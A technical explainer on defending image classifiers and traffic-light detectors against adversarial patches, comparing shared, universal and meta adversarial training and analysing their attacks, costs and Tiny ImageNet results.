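Training the sign classifier on optimised patches in one fixed place gave it almost no robustness to patches elsewhere. Placing the patches at random produced most of the gain in robustness, and optimising their location added a smaller gain. Unlike training against whole-image changes, this training did not reduce performance on clean images. Rao and colleagues suspect that patched images look so different from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't interfere with classifying clean images.

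Trying four directions needs about five times as many forward passes as leaving the patch where it is. When Rao and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 50 forward passes per attack, placing the patch at random and not shifting it did best on CIFAR-10, with an error of 35.7%, lower than any in the table, while trying one direction remained best on the signs. With limited computation, a trainer has to choose between taking more steps on the colours and finding a better position, and two small datasets are not enough to give a general rule.

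The strength of the test matters as much here as the strength of the training. Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on randomly placed patches, using attacks of only 25 steps. Its error was 18.1% against attacks of 100 steps, 37.9% against 500 steps and 57.2% against 1,000 steps. Had they stopped testing at 100 steps, they would have reported less than a third of the error they found at 1,000.

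### Does image-specific training cover universal patches?

Rao and colleagues found that training on image-specific patches also protects against universal ones on CIFAR-10. Universal patches aimed at one target class caused a 74.8% error rate on the normal model and 9.1% on the model trained with four directions, which was about the same as its error rate on clean images. Metzen and colleagues later trained a classifier on image-specific patches for Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, but it had almost no resistance to universal patches.

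Both findings are compatible with the upper bound, because the bound holds only if the inner search comes close to the worst patch. Rao and colleagues used 25 steps per patch in training, and Metzen and colleagues used five. A patch fitted to one image in five steps from a random start can easily be weaker than a universal patch optimised for 2,500 steps. In that case the training attacks no longer bound the universal loss from above, and the model has not been trained against any patch as strong as the one it will face. Metzen and colleagues also used larger patches, covering 14% of the image instead of 6%, which probably widened the gap.

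Even with a perfect search, training against image-specific patches would produce a different model from training against universal ones. Training against image-specific patches uses part of the network's capacity to defend against weaknesses peculiar to single scenes, which a printed sign, fixed in advance, could exploit only by luck. Training against universal patches concentrates on patterns that work across many scenes.

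Mummadi and colleagues compared robustness to universal and image-specific attacks on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which a network labels every pixel. The attacker perturbed the whole image to make the network output the labels of one particular photograph of another street. They recorded the smallest change per pixel, out of 255, that let an attack succeed, so a larger number means a more robust network. Ordinary adversarial training reached 11 against image-specific attacks and 62.5 against universal ones. Their own method, which trains on changes shared by several images, was less robust to image-specific attacks, at 5.9, but more robust to universal ones, at 111.7, with about the same performance on clean images.

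Their explanation is that an image-specific change can erase features, for example by weakening the edges of a window sill, while a universal one can only add patterns that look like the target. This does not fully carry over to patches, because a patch can erase what it covers. But a patch next to a traffic light, like those of Metzen and colleagues, leaves the light uncovered, so it too has to work by adding something.

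### Patches computed in advance

The oldest way to train against universal attacks directly is to compute some beforehand and mix them into the training pictures. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this with ten faint whole-image perturbations and five extra passes through the training data. A newly computed perturbation then changed the label of 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7% before this training. After they computed ten more perturbations against the new weights and trained again, the rate was 80.0%. Further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

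Pérolat and colleagues kept all the old attacks in training, an idea from fictitious play, a game theory procedure in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. In their patch experiments, they computed a new patch against the classifier after every 5,000 updates and added it to the collection used for further training. This avoids the back and forth between a reddish and a greenish patch, since the model has to withstand both. They tested each model on the newest patch, which it had not yet seen, and reported clear gains over normal training on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They believed theirs was the first method to address robustness to patches.

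The collection still changes very slowly, so the model trains on the same few patterns for thousands of updates and can learn to recognise those instead of becoming insensitive to patches in general. Metzen and colleagues and Mummadi and colleagues both describe this overfitting as the main weakness of the approach. The approach is also slow. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 by Mummadi and colleagues, one pass through the training data took 3,118 seconds with the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and 3,840 seconds with fictitious play, compared with 189 seconds for ordinary adversarial training.

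Ordinary adversarial training also gave a better combination of robustness and clean performance than either method in that comparison. Pérolat and colleagues, however, had found that it gave no robustness against universal perturbations of up to 16 out of 255. The training settings may explain the conflict, since Mummadi and colleagues tried a range of attack strengths and weightings. All of these results are for whole-image perturbations, and none of these papers repeated the comparison with patches.

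### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues recompute the attack for every batch but reduce the computation by requiring each perturbation to work only on a group of pictures from that batch. Their method, shared adversarial training (SAT), divides the batch into groups called heaps and computes one perturbation per heap with a few PGD steps from a random start. A batch of 128 pictures with heaps of 64 gives two perturbations, each of which has to work on 64 pictures. SAT takes as much computation as ordinary adversarial training because it still processes all 128 pictures at each step and only averages the gradients within each heap.

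Larger heaps bring the problem closer to the universal one. If ρ(s) is the average loss under the best perturbations for heaps of s pictures, then

$$\rho_{\text{adv}} = \rho(1) \ge \rho(2) \ge \rho(4) \ge \dots \ge \rho(d) \ge \rho_{\text{uni}}$$

where d is the size of the batch, ρ_adv the image-specific loss and ρ_uni the universal one. Each doubling forces two groups of pictures to share one perturbation, which can only weaken the attack. Training on large heaps thus pushes down a tighter upper bound than image-specific training does.

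The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It has no upper limit, so when many pictures share one perturbation, a single picture can dominate the average. For example, across ten pictures, one perturbation might lower the correct class's probability to one in a million on a single picture and leave it at 0.9 on the other nine, for an average loss of 1.48. Another might lower it to 0.25 on all ten, with another class scoring higher each time, for an average of 1.39. The search would select the first, although it fools the model on one picture and the second does so on all ten. Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap the loss at 1.61, the value for a probability of 0.2. The averages become 0.26 and 1.39, and the search selects the second perturbation.

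On CIFAR-10, the smallest universal perturbation found to cause 75% errors had a size of 14.9 for the normal model. SAT with heaps of 64 raised this to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 while accuracy dropped from 93% to 90%.

These perturbations were small, so a few steps were enough to cross the allowed range, but a patch pixel may take any value. When Metzen and colleagues adapted SAT to patches, they used five steps, each a fifth of the full colour range, so that every pixel could get from one end to the other. This search is very coarse, and it restarts from random colours at every batch, discarding what the previous batch found. The resulting classifier was hardly more robust to universal patches than one trained without a defence.

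### Universal adversarial training

Universal adversarial training (UAT), the method of Shafahi and colleagues, keeps a single perturbation throughout training and never reinitializes it. For each batch, it updates the weights once on the perturbed images, then moves the perturbation one signed gradient step to increase the loss. These small steps add up over tens of thousands of batches, and training takes only twice the computation of normal training. A variant computes both updates from the same backward pass, which adds almost no computation to normal training.

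Universal adversarial training (UAT) worked well against whole-image perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a universal attack reduced the normal model's accuracy to 9.2%, while the UAT model still reached 91.8%. UAT lowered clean accuracy only from 95.2% to 93.5%. A network trained with seven-step image-specific attacks, which took about four times as much computation as UAT, reached 86.1% under attack and 87.3% without. On ImageNet, UAT raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, and the variant that needed the least computation raised it to 28.3%. Both lost seven or eight points of clean accuracy.

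Mummadi and colleagues doubted early on that one slowly changing perturbation could keep up with the model's changing weights. Metzen and colleagues ran UAT on patches with a step of 0.01 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel needs at least a hundred updates to cross that range, during which the weights also change at least a hundred times. If the model learns to ignore the current patch, the search can move away from it only in small steps and may stay near a pattern that no longer works.

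The model also trains against only one patch at a time, so training does not require it to withstand others. In tests by Metzen and colleagues, the UAT classifier resisted attack patches optimised from random colours, as its own training patch had been, but failed against patches optimised from resized training pictures.

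## The meta adversarial training algorithm, step by step

MAT stores a collection of patches, a thousand in the largest experiment by Metzen and colleagues, whereas UAT stores only one. For each training image, the algorithm takes a patch from the collection, strengthens it with a few gradient steps against the current weights, and trains the model on the image with the strengthened patch in it. It then moves the stored patch part of the way towards the strengthened version. The stored patches, called meta-patches, are learned starting points from which a short search should reach a strong attack.

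This works only if a patch stays useful while the weights change. Metzen and colleagues rely on *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), which measured how well image-specific attacks carry over between copies of one network saved at different stages of adversarial training. Between copies saved one epoch (one pass through the training data) apart, the attacks scored above 0.93 on two measures for which 1 means equal damage to both copies. MAT needs patches to stay useful for much less than an epoch, because with a thousand meta-patches and batches of 128 images, it returns to each one after about eight weight updates on average. The evidence for universal patches is indirect, though, because the measurements covered only image-specific attacks.

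### Reptile, a rule for learning where to start

The rule that updates the meta-patches comes from meta-learning, a branch of machine learning that trains a system so that it can pick up new tasks quickly. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, looked for initial weights from which a network needs only a few gradient steps to master an unfamiliar task. Their algorithm, Reptile, draws a task at random, trains on it for k steps from the current starting weights φ, and arrives at weights φ̃. It then moves the starting weights a fraction ε of the way there and goes on to another task:

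$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \varepsilon\,(\tilde\phi - \phi)$$

One test of Reptile used sine waves. Each task was a wave of random height and phase, and the network had to predict the whole curve from ten points. The random waves average out to zero at every position, so a network trained on all of them together learns to predict zero everywhere, which doesn't fit any particular wave. A network with Reptile's starting weights also predicted roughly zero at first, but after 32 gradient steps on the ten points, its predictions followed the wave closely.

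When k is 1, Reptile reduces to training on all tasks together. Taking more steps per task gives a different result. Suppose there are two tasks and a single adjustable number φ. Task A has the loss 9φ², which is lowest at φ = 0, and task B has the loss (φ − 1)², which is lowest at φ = 1. Joint training minimises the sum and settles at 0.1, because the steep loss of task A dominates. If Reptile instead takes enough steps to solve each task completely, it pulls φ equally strongly towards 0 and 1 and settles around 0.5. This is a better starting point because it is closer to the solution for task B, and task A's loss is so steep that a few steps still bring φ back to 0.

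Nichol and colleagues worked out the general case with a Taylor expansion. For k steps of size α on different batches of pictures from one task, the average direction of Reptile's update is

$$k\cdot\text{AvgGrad} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}k(k-1)\,\alpha\cdot\text{AvgGradInner}$$

AvgGrad is the ordinary average gradient, and subtracting it lowers the loss. AvgGradInner is half the gradient of the inner product between the gradients on two batches. This inner product is large when a step that helps on one batch also helps on the other, and Reptile increases it by subtracting the whole expression. When k = 1 the second term is zero, and when k = 5 the two weights are 5 and 10α, so the second term matters more with more or larger steps. The approximation holds only while αk is small.

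Reptile gets this effect without computing second derivatives. MAML, an older method, differentiates through the training steps and so needs more computation and memory (OpenAI's *Reptile*, 2018). Metzen and colleagues chose Reptile for its low overhead and note that other gradient-based meta-learning methods could replace it.

In MAT, the pixels of a patch take the place of the network weights in Reptile. The task is to fool the current model on the current picture, so it changes with every picture and every weight update. A network trained with Reptile still has to learn each new task when someone uses it, which took 50 gradient steps per task in one of the image tests by Nichol and colleagues. MAT uses its learned starting points only to generate attacks during training. The finished model is an ordinary network that needs no adaptation at run time, and engineers can delete the meta-patches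 once training ends.

### Building the collection

Before training starts, the INIT procedure fills the collection with P entries, each with a patch, a target class that later steps will push the model towards, and a step size. The target and step size never change. They are meant to keep the patches different from one another, because training on a thousand patches that all exploit the same weakness would protect the model little better than training on one.

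The algorithm assigns target classes to the meta-patches in rotation, so with 1,000 meta-patches, each of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes gets five. Metzen and colleagues expect the loss to have at least one separate peak per class, at the patch that best imitates that class. A search that starts near one peak seldom reaches another, so they chose the number of meta-patches, P, roughly in proportion to the number of classes.

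In an untargeted attack, the gradient determines which wrong class the network predicts. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, noticed that this often produces uninteresting errors on datasets with many similar classes, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They pushed each picture towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. MAT instead uses fixed targets that spread the mistakes over all classes.

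INIT offers two ways to choose the starting colours. The random version draws every pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1. The data version shrinks a training picture of the target class to the size of the patch, so a meta-patch for "chimpanzee" begins as a small picture of a chimpanzee. Such a patch already pushes the model towards the target class, and Metzen and colleagues cite work in which patches of natural texture fooled a model without optimisation. Starting from a picture also lets the search explore a region that it rarely reaches from noise. On Tiny ImageNet, going back to random colours did more harm than any other change they tried.

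The step size α comes from a log-uniform distribution between 0.0001 and 0.1, so about a third of the entries fall in each of the ranges 0.0001–0.001, 0.001–0.01 and 0.01–0.1. A plain uniform draw would put 90% of them above 0.01. Large steps explore widely different patterns, and small ones refine a pattern that already works. Using a range of values also avoids having to find one good step size, which helps because Metzen and colleagues found the older methods very sensitive to that choice.

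Patches with very small step sizes barely change. With α = 0.0001, five steps can shift a pixel by at most 0.0005, and at the update rate of 0.25 that Metzen and colleagues used, the stored patch changes by only a quarter of that. Taking a pixel from black to full brightness would need at least 8,000 uses. Such a patch stays more or less as it started, which is probably one reason the starting colours matter so much.

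### Choosing a patch for each picture

For each training picture, SELECT draws F entries from the collection at random, along with a random position for each. (F alone is the number of draws, while F(x, ξ, r) is still the function that pastes a patch into a picture.) SELECT pastes each patch unchanged, computes the loss for the picture's correct label, and keeps the draw with the highest loss. If F is 1, it returns that draw without computing the loss.

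Without this competition, much of the training would use patches that the model has already learned to ignore. One draw has a 10% chance of giving a patch and position from the worst tenth for a given picture. The chance of getting at least one rises to 41% with five draws and 65% with ten. In tests by Metzen and colleagues, the gain in robustness levelled off at ten draws.

The paper's pseudocode scores one draw before its loop and F more inside it, for a total of F + 1, whereas the text and the cost estimate count F. The extra draw has little effect on the result, raising the 41% to 47% when F = 5.

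The pseudocode also doesn't check whether the target class drawn is the correct one. If it is, the later steps would help the model instead of attacking it. On Tiny ImageNet this would affect one draw in 200, and such a patch rarely has the highest loss of the five drawn. The problem would be more common with few classes and a single draw.

SELECT also has an effect that Metzen and colleagues do not discuss. The algorithm changes a meta-patch only when it uses that patch, so one that the model resists for a while stays in the collection almost unchanged. If later weight updates make the model vulnerable to it again, its loss rises and SELECT becomes more likely to choose it. The collection is thus a kind of archive, like the stored attacks of Pérolat and colleagues, except that its patches keep adapting.

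### One training step

Starting from the selected meta-patch Ξ, the inner maximisation takes K signed gradient steps on the current picture x, with the position r and the weights θ fixed:

$$\xi^{(0)} = \Xi,\qquad \xi^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\left[\xi^{(k)} - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\xi L\big(\theta, F(x,\xi^{(k)},r), y_{\text{target}}\big)\right)\right]$$

The main text of Metzen and colleagues gives the formula for the untargeted attack, which adds the step to raise the loss for the correct label y. A targeted attack subtracts the step to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues give both forms. The projection Π still keeps every colour value between 0 and 1.

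The outer minimisation then pastes the resulting patch ξ^(K) into the same picture at the same position and makes one ordinary weight update to lower the loss for the correct label. This step does not use the target class, so the model learns to predict the correct label whichever wrong class the patch targets. The pseudocode trains only on patched pictures, whereas Rao and colleagues make half of every batch clean. Clean accuracy still did not drop in Metzen and colleagues' tests. Even the large Tiny ImageNet patch leaves 86% of each picture untouched.

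A detector that sees a patch on almost every object during training may treat the patch as part of the object and report more false detections. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) pastes patches onto objects, but only with a certain probability, to reduce this risk. Metzen and colleagues kept patches away from all labelled traffic lights in their detector training, so the detector could not learn to associate the two.

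Finally, the Reptile update moves the stored patch towards the sharpened one at a rate σ:

$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi^{(K)}$$

This example follows one pixel through the whole step, with α = 0.05, K = 3 and σ = 0.25. The meta-patch's value at this pixel is 0.40. If the slope of the target-class loss is negative, negative and then positive over the three iterations, the signed moves are +, + and −.

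| Stage | Pixel value |
|---|---|
| Stored meta-patch | 0.40 |
| After the first step (+0.05) | 0.45 |
| After the second step (+0.05) | 0.50 |
| After the third step (−0.05) | 0.45 |
| Value in the patch that the model trains on | 0.45 |
| Meta-patch after the update, 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.45 | 0.4125 |

The pixel changes by 0.05 in the training patch but by only 0.0125 in the stored meta-patch. The next time training samples this meta-patch, for another picture, the pixel starts from 0.4125 and the model's weights are slightly different. Changes that help the attack on most pictures build up in the stored patch, while updates from other pictures gradually undo changes that help on only one.

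If the same meta-patch is selected for several pictures in a batch, a separate copy is refined for each picture and the update averages the results. For example, if a pixel goes from 0.40 to 0.45 for one picture and to 0.35 for another, the average is 0.40 and the stored value does not change. If patches were drawn evenly from a thousand entries, only about 12% of the pictures in a batch of 128 would share a meta-patch with another picture. Selection by loss raises this share somewhat because the strongest patches are chosen more often. Most of the averaging still happens from batch to batch, through the small rate σ.

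Metzen and colleagues used the following settings. The classifier column gives those of their full version for Tiny ImageNet, and the detector column gives their default for the Bosch traffic lights.

| Setting | Classifier | Traffic-light detector |
|---|---|---|
| Number of meta-patches P | 1,000 | 10 |
| Starting colours | training pictures | random |
| Draws per picture F | 5 | 1 |
| Signed steps K | 5 | 3 |
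| Step size α | 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| Reptile rate σ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Patch and picture size | 24 × 24 in 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 in 1280 × 704 |
| Pictures per batch | 128 | 1 |
| Epochs | 75 | 15 |

The detector distinguishes four classes, which explains why its list has only ten patches. Storage is not a problem in either case, since a thousand patches of 24 by 24 pixels in three colours come to about 1.7 million numbers.

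### UAT as a special case

Metzen and colleagues describe UAT as the special case with K = 1 and σ = 1, and in their experiments it also uses a single patch with a fixed step size. In the example above, UAT would make one move, from 0.40 to 0.45, train the model on 0.45 and store 0.45. Because the training patch and the stored patch are always the same, the step size controls both the strength of the attack and how much the stored patch changes. A large step produces a strong attack on the current picture but changes the stored patch sharply after each new one, while a small step keeps the stored patch steady but barely improves the attack before the model trains on it.

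MAT updates the training patch and the stored patch by different amounts. With α = 0.05 and K = 5, a pixel of the training patch can move up to 0.25 from its starting value, while the stored pixel moves by at most 0.0625. According to the analysis by Nichol and colleagues, taking only one step, as in UAT, also reduces the update to plain joint training, which ignores how much further steps would improve a starting point. For this reason, Metzen and colleagues expect UAT to produce weaker starting points.

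MAT with K = 1 resembles UAT but differs in two ways. First, MAT adjusts the patch on the current image and then trains the model on the adjusted patch, whereas UAT updates the weights before the perturbation, so the model trains on a perturbation last adjusted on the previous batch. Second, MAT takes a signed gradient step for each image and averages the resulting patches, whereas UAT averages the gradients over the batch and takes the sign of the average.

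Suppose the loss has slopes of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5 at some pixel for three pictures, and the attacker is trying to increase the loss. The average slope is −0.1, so UAT moves the pixel down by a full step. MAT moves it up by a third of a step, because the slope is positive for two of the three pictures. Taking the sign of each picture's slope before averaging prevents one picture with an extreme slope from determining the update. Shafahi and colleagues cap each picture's loss for a similar reason when they compute universal attacks. With batches of one picture, as in the traffic-light training, this difference between UAT and MAT disappears.

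### Why all the steps reuse one picture

The universal attack in the earlier sections draws new pictures at every step, whereas MAT uses the same picture and patch position for all K steps and for the weight update that follows. The training patch therefore starts from a universal patch and is refined for one picture. This makes it stronger on that picture than a universal patch, so the model trains against a biased estimate of the universal loss.

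Metzen and colleagues accept this bias to reduce noise and make computation more efficient, and they expect the overfitting to be weak with K no larger than 10. The gradient from a single image is a noisy estimate of the average gradient over all images, so if each of five steps used a different image, the steps could undo one another. Repeated steps on one image reliably raise the loss on the image that the model is about to learn from.

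K steps of size α can change a pixel by at most Kα. For K = 5 and the median step size of about 0.003, that is 0.016, or 1.6% of the colour range. Only entries with α above 0.02, roughly a quarter of the collection, can change any pixel by more than 0.1. The image-specific part of a training patch is therefore usually a small change to the stored pattern, though it can reach half the colour range for the few entries with steps close to 0.1.

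By the same arithmetic, one of the comparisons has a weakness. When Metzen and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, they drew its step sizes from the same range and started each patch from random colours. In half of its training patches, therefore, no pixel changed by more than 0.016, and the patches remained almost pure noise. This probably explains much of the method's failure against universal patches. Metzen and colleagues say that they did not tune the older methods' step sizes extensively and that another value might have improved those methods.

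Reusing one picture for all K steps also changes the theory behind Reptile. Nichol and colleagues found that momentum, which carries the influence of one batch into the next steps, made Reptile worse. They took this as a sign that the algorithm works because successive steps come from different batches. When every step uses the same picture, the inner product of two gradients in their formula becomes the squared length of one gradient. For an attacker who climbs the loss, the extra term then favours starting points where the loss is steep, from which a few steps gain a lot. That suits MAT, but nothing within the K steps trains the patch to work on other pictures, so universality has to come from the slow updates across many pictures. This analysis holds only loosely for MAT, because the formula assumes ordinary gradient steps, and signed steps discard the size of the gradient.

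An experiment by Nichol and colleagues suggests that the reuse does little harm. They varied the number of steps and the batch size until successive batches contained the same examples. Reptile's results did not get worse, although those of a related method did. The network in that experiment learned to recognise handwritten characters, so the result provides little direct evidence about patches.

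Later work also found stored starting points useful for image-specific attacks. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) replaces the random start of a one-step attack with a perturbation from the previous batch, the previous epoch, or a running average over all earlier epochs. The running average is the closest to a meta-patch, but it is kept separately for each training image, whereas a meta-patch has to be useful on all of them.

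### What the training costs

Almost all the computation goes into forward passes, which compute the network's output for a picture, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Standard training needs one pair of passes per picture in each update. Adversarial training with K attack steps needs K + 1 pairs, K for the patch and one for the weights. MAT needs the same K + 1 pairs, plus F forward passes for the selection if F is greater than 1. The Reptile update is a weighted average of two patches and takes almost no computation.

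A small K is enough because the starting points are learned. With K = 5, the attacks for a batch of 128 pictures use 640 pairs of passes, 250 times fewer than the 160,000 that a universal attack uses in the classifier tests.

Renewing the patches less often can save computation. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* describes training in rounds. In each round, the attacker optimises patches against the current detector, and the defender then hardens the detector against them. A patch from the second round is a second-order patch, and so on. The attacker can search for longer in each round, but the detector trains for a whole round on patches computed for an earlier state of its weights. MAT renews its patches at every update, using a short search each time.

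Metzen and colleagues report that MAT takes about two days to train, about one hour longer than ordinary adversarial training and more than four times the 11 hours for standard training. Their claim that MAT takes "little extra computation" therefore holds only in comparison with adversarial training.

The figure of one hour is hard to reconcile with the classifier's settings, K = 5 and F = 5. According to *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (2022), a forward pass, the gradient for the layer outputs and the gradient for the weights each take about the same amount of compute. If each counts as one unit, a forward and backward pass together take three units, adversarial training takes 18 units per picture, and the five selection passes add 5 more, or 28%. *Efficient Neural Network Training via Forward and Backward Propagation Sparsification* (2021)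 puts the compute for a backward pass at two to three times that of a forward pass. At three times, the selection passes add 21%. If the software skips the gradient for the weights during the attack steps, which don't need it, adversarial training takes only 13 units and the selection passes add 38%.

On a run of about 47 hours, these shares come to between 10 and 18 hours rather than one. The reported times fit a single draw better. If standard training takes 11 hours for 3 units, then 13 units take about 48 hours, matching the reported two days, and with F = 1 MAT adds only the random draws and the averaging. The five selection passes would bring the total to about 66 hours. The match with F = 1 may be a coincidence, because actual timings also depend on hardware and on fixed work such as loading pictures. A team using the full classifier settings should still allow a quarter to a third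 more time than adversarial training takes. The default detector settings, with three steps and one draw, need four pairs of passes per picture and no selection passes.

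## What meta adversarial training achieved in digital tests

The digital tests of meta adversarial training (MAT) covered an image classifier and a traffic-light detector. Almost any model looks robust when the search for patches is weak, so interpreting the results requires considering the attacks as much as the training.

### The attacks

The basic attack was the universal search described earlier, stochastic PGD (S-PGD), with 2,500 steps per run against the classifiers. Metzen and colleagues did not test with MAT's meta-patches because the model had trained on them, which might have biased the result.

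The researchers tried seven step sizes for the attack, from 0.0001 to 0.1, and three amounts of momentum. The step size shrank to 1% of its starting value during each run, so the search made large moves first and small corrections at the end. For each trained model, they kept the combination that did the most damage.

The digital tests used three variations of S-PGD to keep it from stopping at a low peak of the loss. A data start begins the search from a shrunken or cropped picture from the dataset instead of random colours, ideally the picture that causes the highest loss among many candidates. Before pasting the patch, the low-frequency attack converts it into frequencies, deletes those above a cutoff and converts the rest back, which leaves only coarser patterns.

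The third variation, the transfer attack, was run against the current model after every epoch of training. It started from whichever patch from earlier epochs now did the most damage, and every fifth epoch it added a search from random colours. A patch found early in training may still work at the end, even if a new search no longer leads to it. Real attackers would not have the earlier states of a carmaker's model, but if the transfer attack succeeds, an effective patch exists and a luckier search could find it.

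The tests cover 84 combinations of settings: two kinds of start, seven step sizes, three momentum values, and the filter on or off. Running all of them takes about 13 million pairs of forward and backward passes for each trained model. This is one reason Metzen and colleagues chose Tiny ImageNet, whose images are only 64 by 64 pixels.

### Gradient masking and an attack without gradients

Every attack described so far follows the gradient, but a model can have a useless gradient and still be easy to fool. Suppose a program rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. Raising a pixel from 0.51 to 0.52 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Raising it to 0.56 changes the rounded value to 0.6 and may change the label. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can also arise by accident during adversarial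 training, if the model learns a misleading gradient instead of learning to resist patches.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on masking. Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking, such as an attack without access to the gradient doing better than an attack with it. This should not happen, because the attacker with the gradient knows strictly more.

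To check for this sign, Metzen and colleagues used Patch-RS, an attack from *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) that needs only the model's score for each class. The search starts with a patch of randomly placed squares in extreme colours. At each step it recolours a random square or moves the patch, recomputes the loss, and keeps the change only if the attack improves. The squares shrink over time, and at the end the search adjusts single colour channels.

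Patch-RS is a strong attack. Croce and colleagues used it to make universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture, each meant to make a model assign any picture to one chosen class. On a normally trained VGG network the patches succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the best attack that estimated the gradient from scores and 3.3% for the better of two attacks transferred from another network. They also compared Patch-RS with a gradient attack that had full access to the model, using smaller patches fitted to single pictures. The gradient attack fooled VGG on 98.3% of pictures and Patch-RS on 87.8%. On a model without gradient masking, Patch-RS should therefore do somewhat worse than a gradient attack.

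### Results on Tiny ImageNet

The classifier was a small residual network. Metzen and colleagues trained each version from scratch five times and averaged the results. The patches were 24 by 24 pixels, covered about 14% of each picture, and appeared at random positions. All the adversarial methods used patches of this size in training. The table gives accuracy as a fraction from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean | Random starts | Data starts | Low-frequency | Transfer | Worst of these attacks | Patch-RS |
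|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| SAT | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| UAT | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MAT | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The worst case is sometimes lower than every single attack, presumably because they took the minimum for each of the five runs before averaging.

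MAT's worst-case accuracy was 0.53, about nine tenths of its clean accuracy and only two points below what the standard model reached without any patch. None of the older methods got above 0.09. Part of MAT's remaining six-point loss may come from the patch hiding the object, since any square that covers 14% of a small picture can do that, whatever its pattern. The tables give no results for a blank patch, which would separate this effect from that of the adversarial pattern.

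The UAT results are the clearest example of a weak attack making a defence look stronger than it is. UAT's accuracy was 0.49 on clean images and 0.41 against attacks with random starts, even though the search covered all step sizes and momentum values. Anyone who tested only with random starts, as was common, would have reported a successful defence. Starting the attacks from pictures reduced accuracy to 0.09.

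From random starts, only a few combinations of step size and momentum found a strong patch against adversarial training and SAT. A tester using one fixed setting would probably have missed it and reported much higher accuracy. Metzen and colleagues suspect that this has happened in earlier work. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) reports a comparable case for patches fitted to single pictures. Its attack ran 20 steps at every candidate position, then another 480 at the most promising fifth. Accuracy for two common networks was much lower than an earlier paper had reported.

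The Patch-RS results show a warning sign of gradient masking for UAT but not for MAT. Patch-RS cut UAT's accuracy to 0.27, while S-PGD from random starts cut it only to 0.41. Either UAT's gradient was partly misleading or the searches from random colours got stuck at poor local maxima. MAT's accuracy under Patch-RS was 0.57, slightly higher than under any gradient attack, as expected for a model without gradient masking.

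Patch-RS's failure against MAT makes masking less likely but cannot rule it out. Metzen and colleagues do not state how many queries Patch-RS used, or whether it computed one universal patch or a new one for each picture. If it fitted patches to single pictures, it had an advantage over S-PGD, so the UAT comparison is weaker evidence and MAT's result looks stronger. Patch-RS was also not a very strong attack as they ran it, since it only brought adversarial training down to 0.23, while S-PGD brought it down to 0.06.

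MAT also had the highest clean accuracy, four points above standard training. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, meaning that the patches keep the network from memorising its training pictures. Most of the gain does not depend on MAT. Adversarial training gained two points and SAT gained three. Two simple kinds of augmentation also gained two points each. CutMix pastes a piece of another training picture into each picture, and the other method pastes in a patch of random noise. Neither augmentation gave any protection, and worst-case accuracy stayed at 0.02 for both. Training a network to cope with a covered region evidently does not teach it to resist a pattern optimised to mislead it.

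The strongest patches against the other models often resembled the class they made the model predict. On a picture of a chimpanzee, one patch made the standard model predict "police van", and others made the SAT model predict "ladybug" or "orange". The patches found against the MAT model were not recognisable as anything. Patches computed for the other models did not fool the MAT model.

### Which parts of the method matter

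Metzen and colleagues also trained versions of MAT with one part changed at a time.

| Version | Random starts | Data starts | Low-frequency | Transfer | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Meta-patches start from random colours | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| No target classes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One draw instead of five (F = 1) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
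| One gradient step (K = 1) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Stored patch fully replaced (σ = 1) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The starting colours of the meta-patches affect MAT's results far more than anything else. When they are random, MAT resists searches that start from random colours but does badly against searches that start from data and against the low-frequency attack. UAT has the same weakness in a more severe form. Even a thousand meta-patches did not spread far enough from noise to cover patterns that resemble real objects.

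The other four changes each lowered the worst-case result by three to eight points. Metzen and colleagues take this as support for the meta-learning part of the method, meaning the several steps per picture and the slow update of the stored patch. That support comes almost entirely from the transfer attack. Without that attack, the versions with one gradient step, full replacement or no targets would have worst cases of about 0.53, 0.55 and 0.56, as good as the full method's. The difference may well be real, since the transfer attack did find patches that work, but it is small, and the tables don't give the spread over the five runs.

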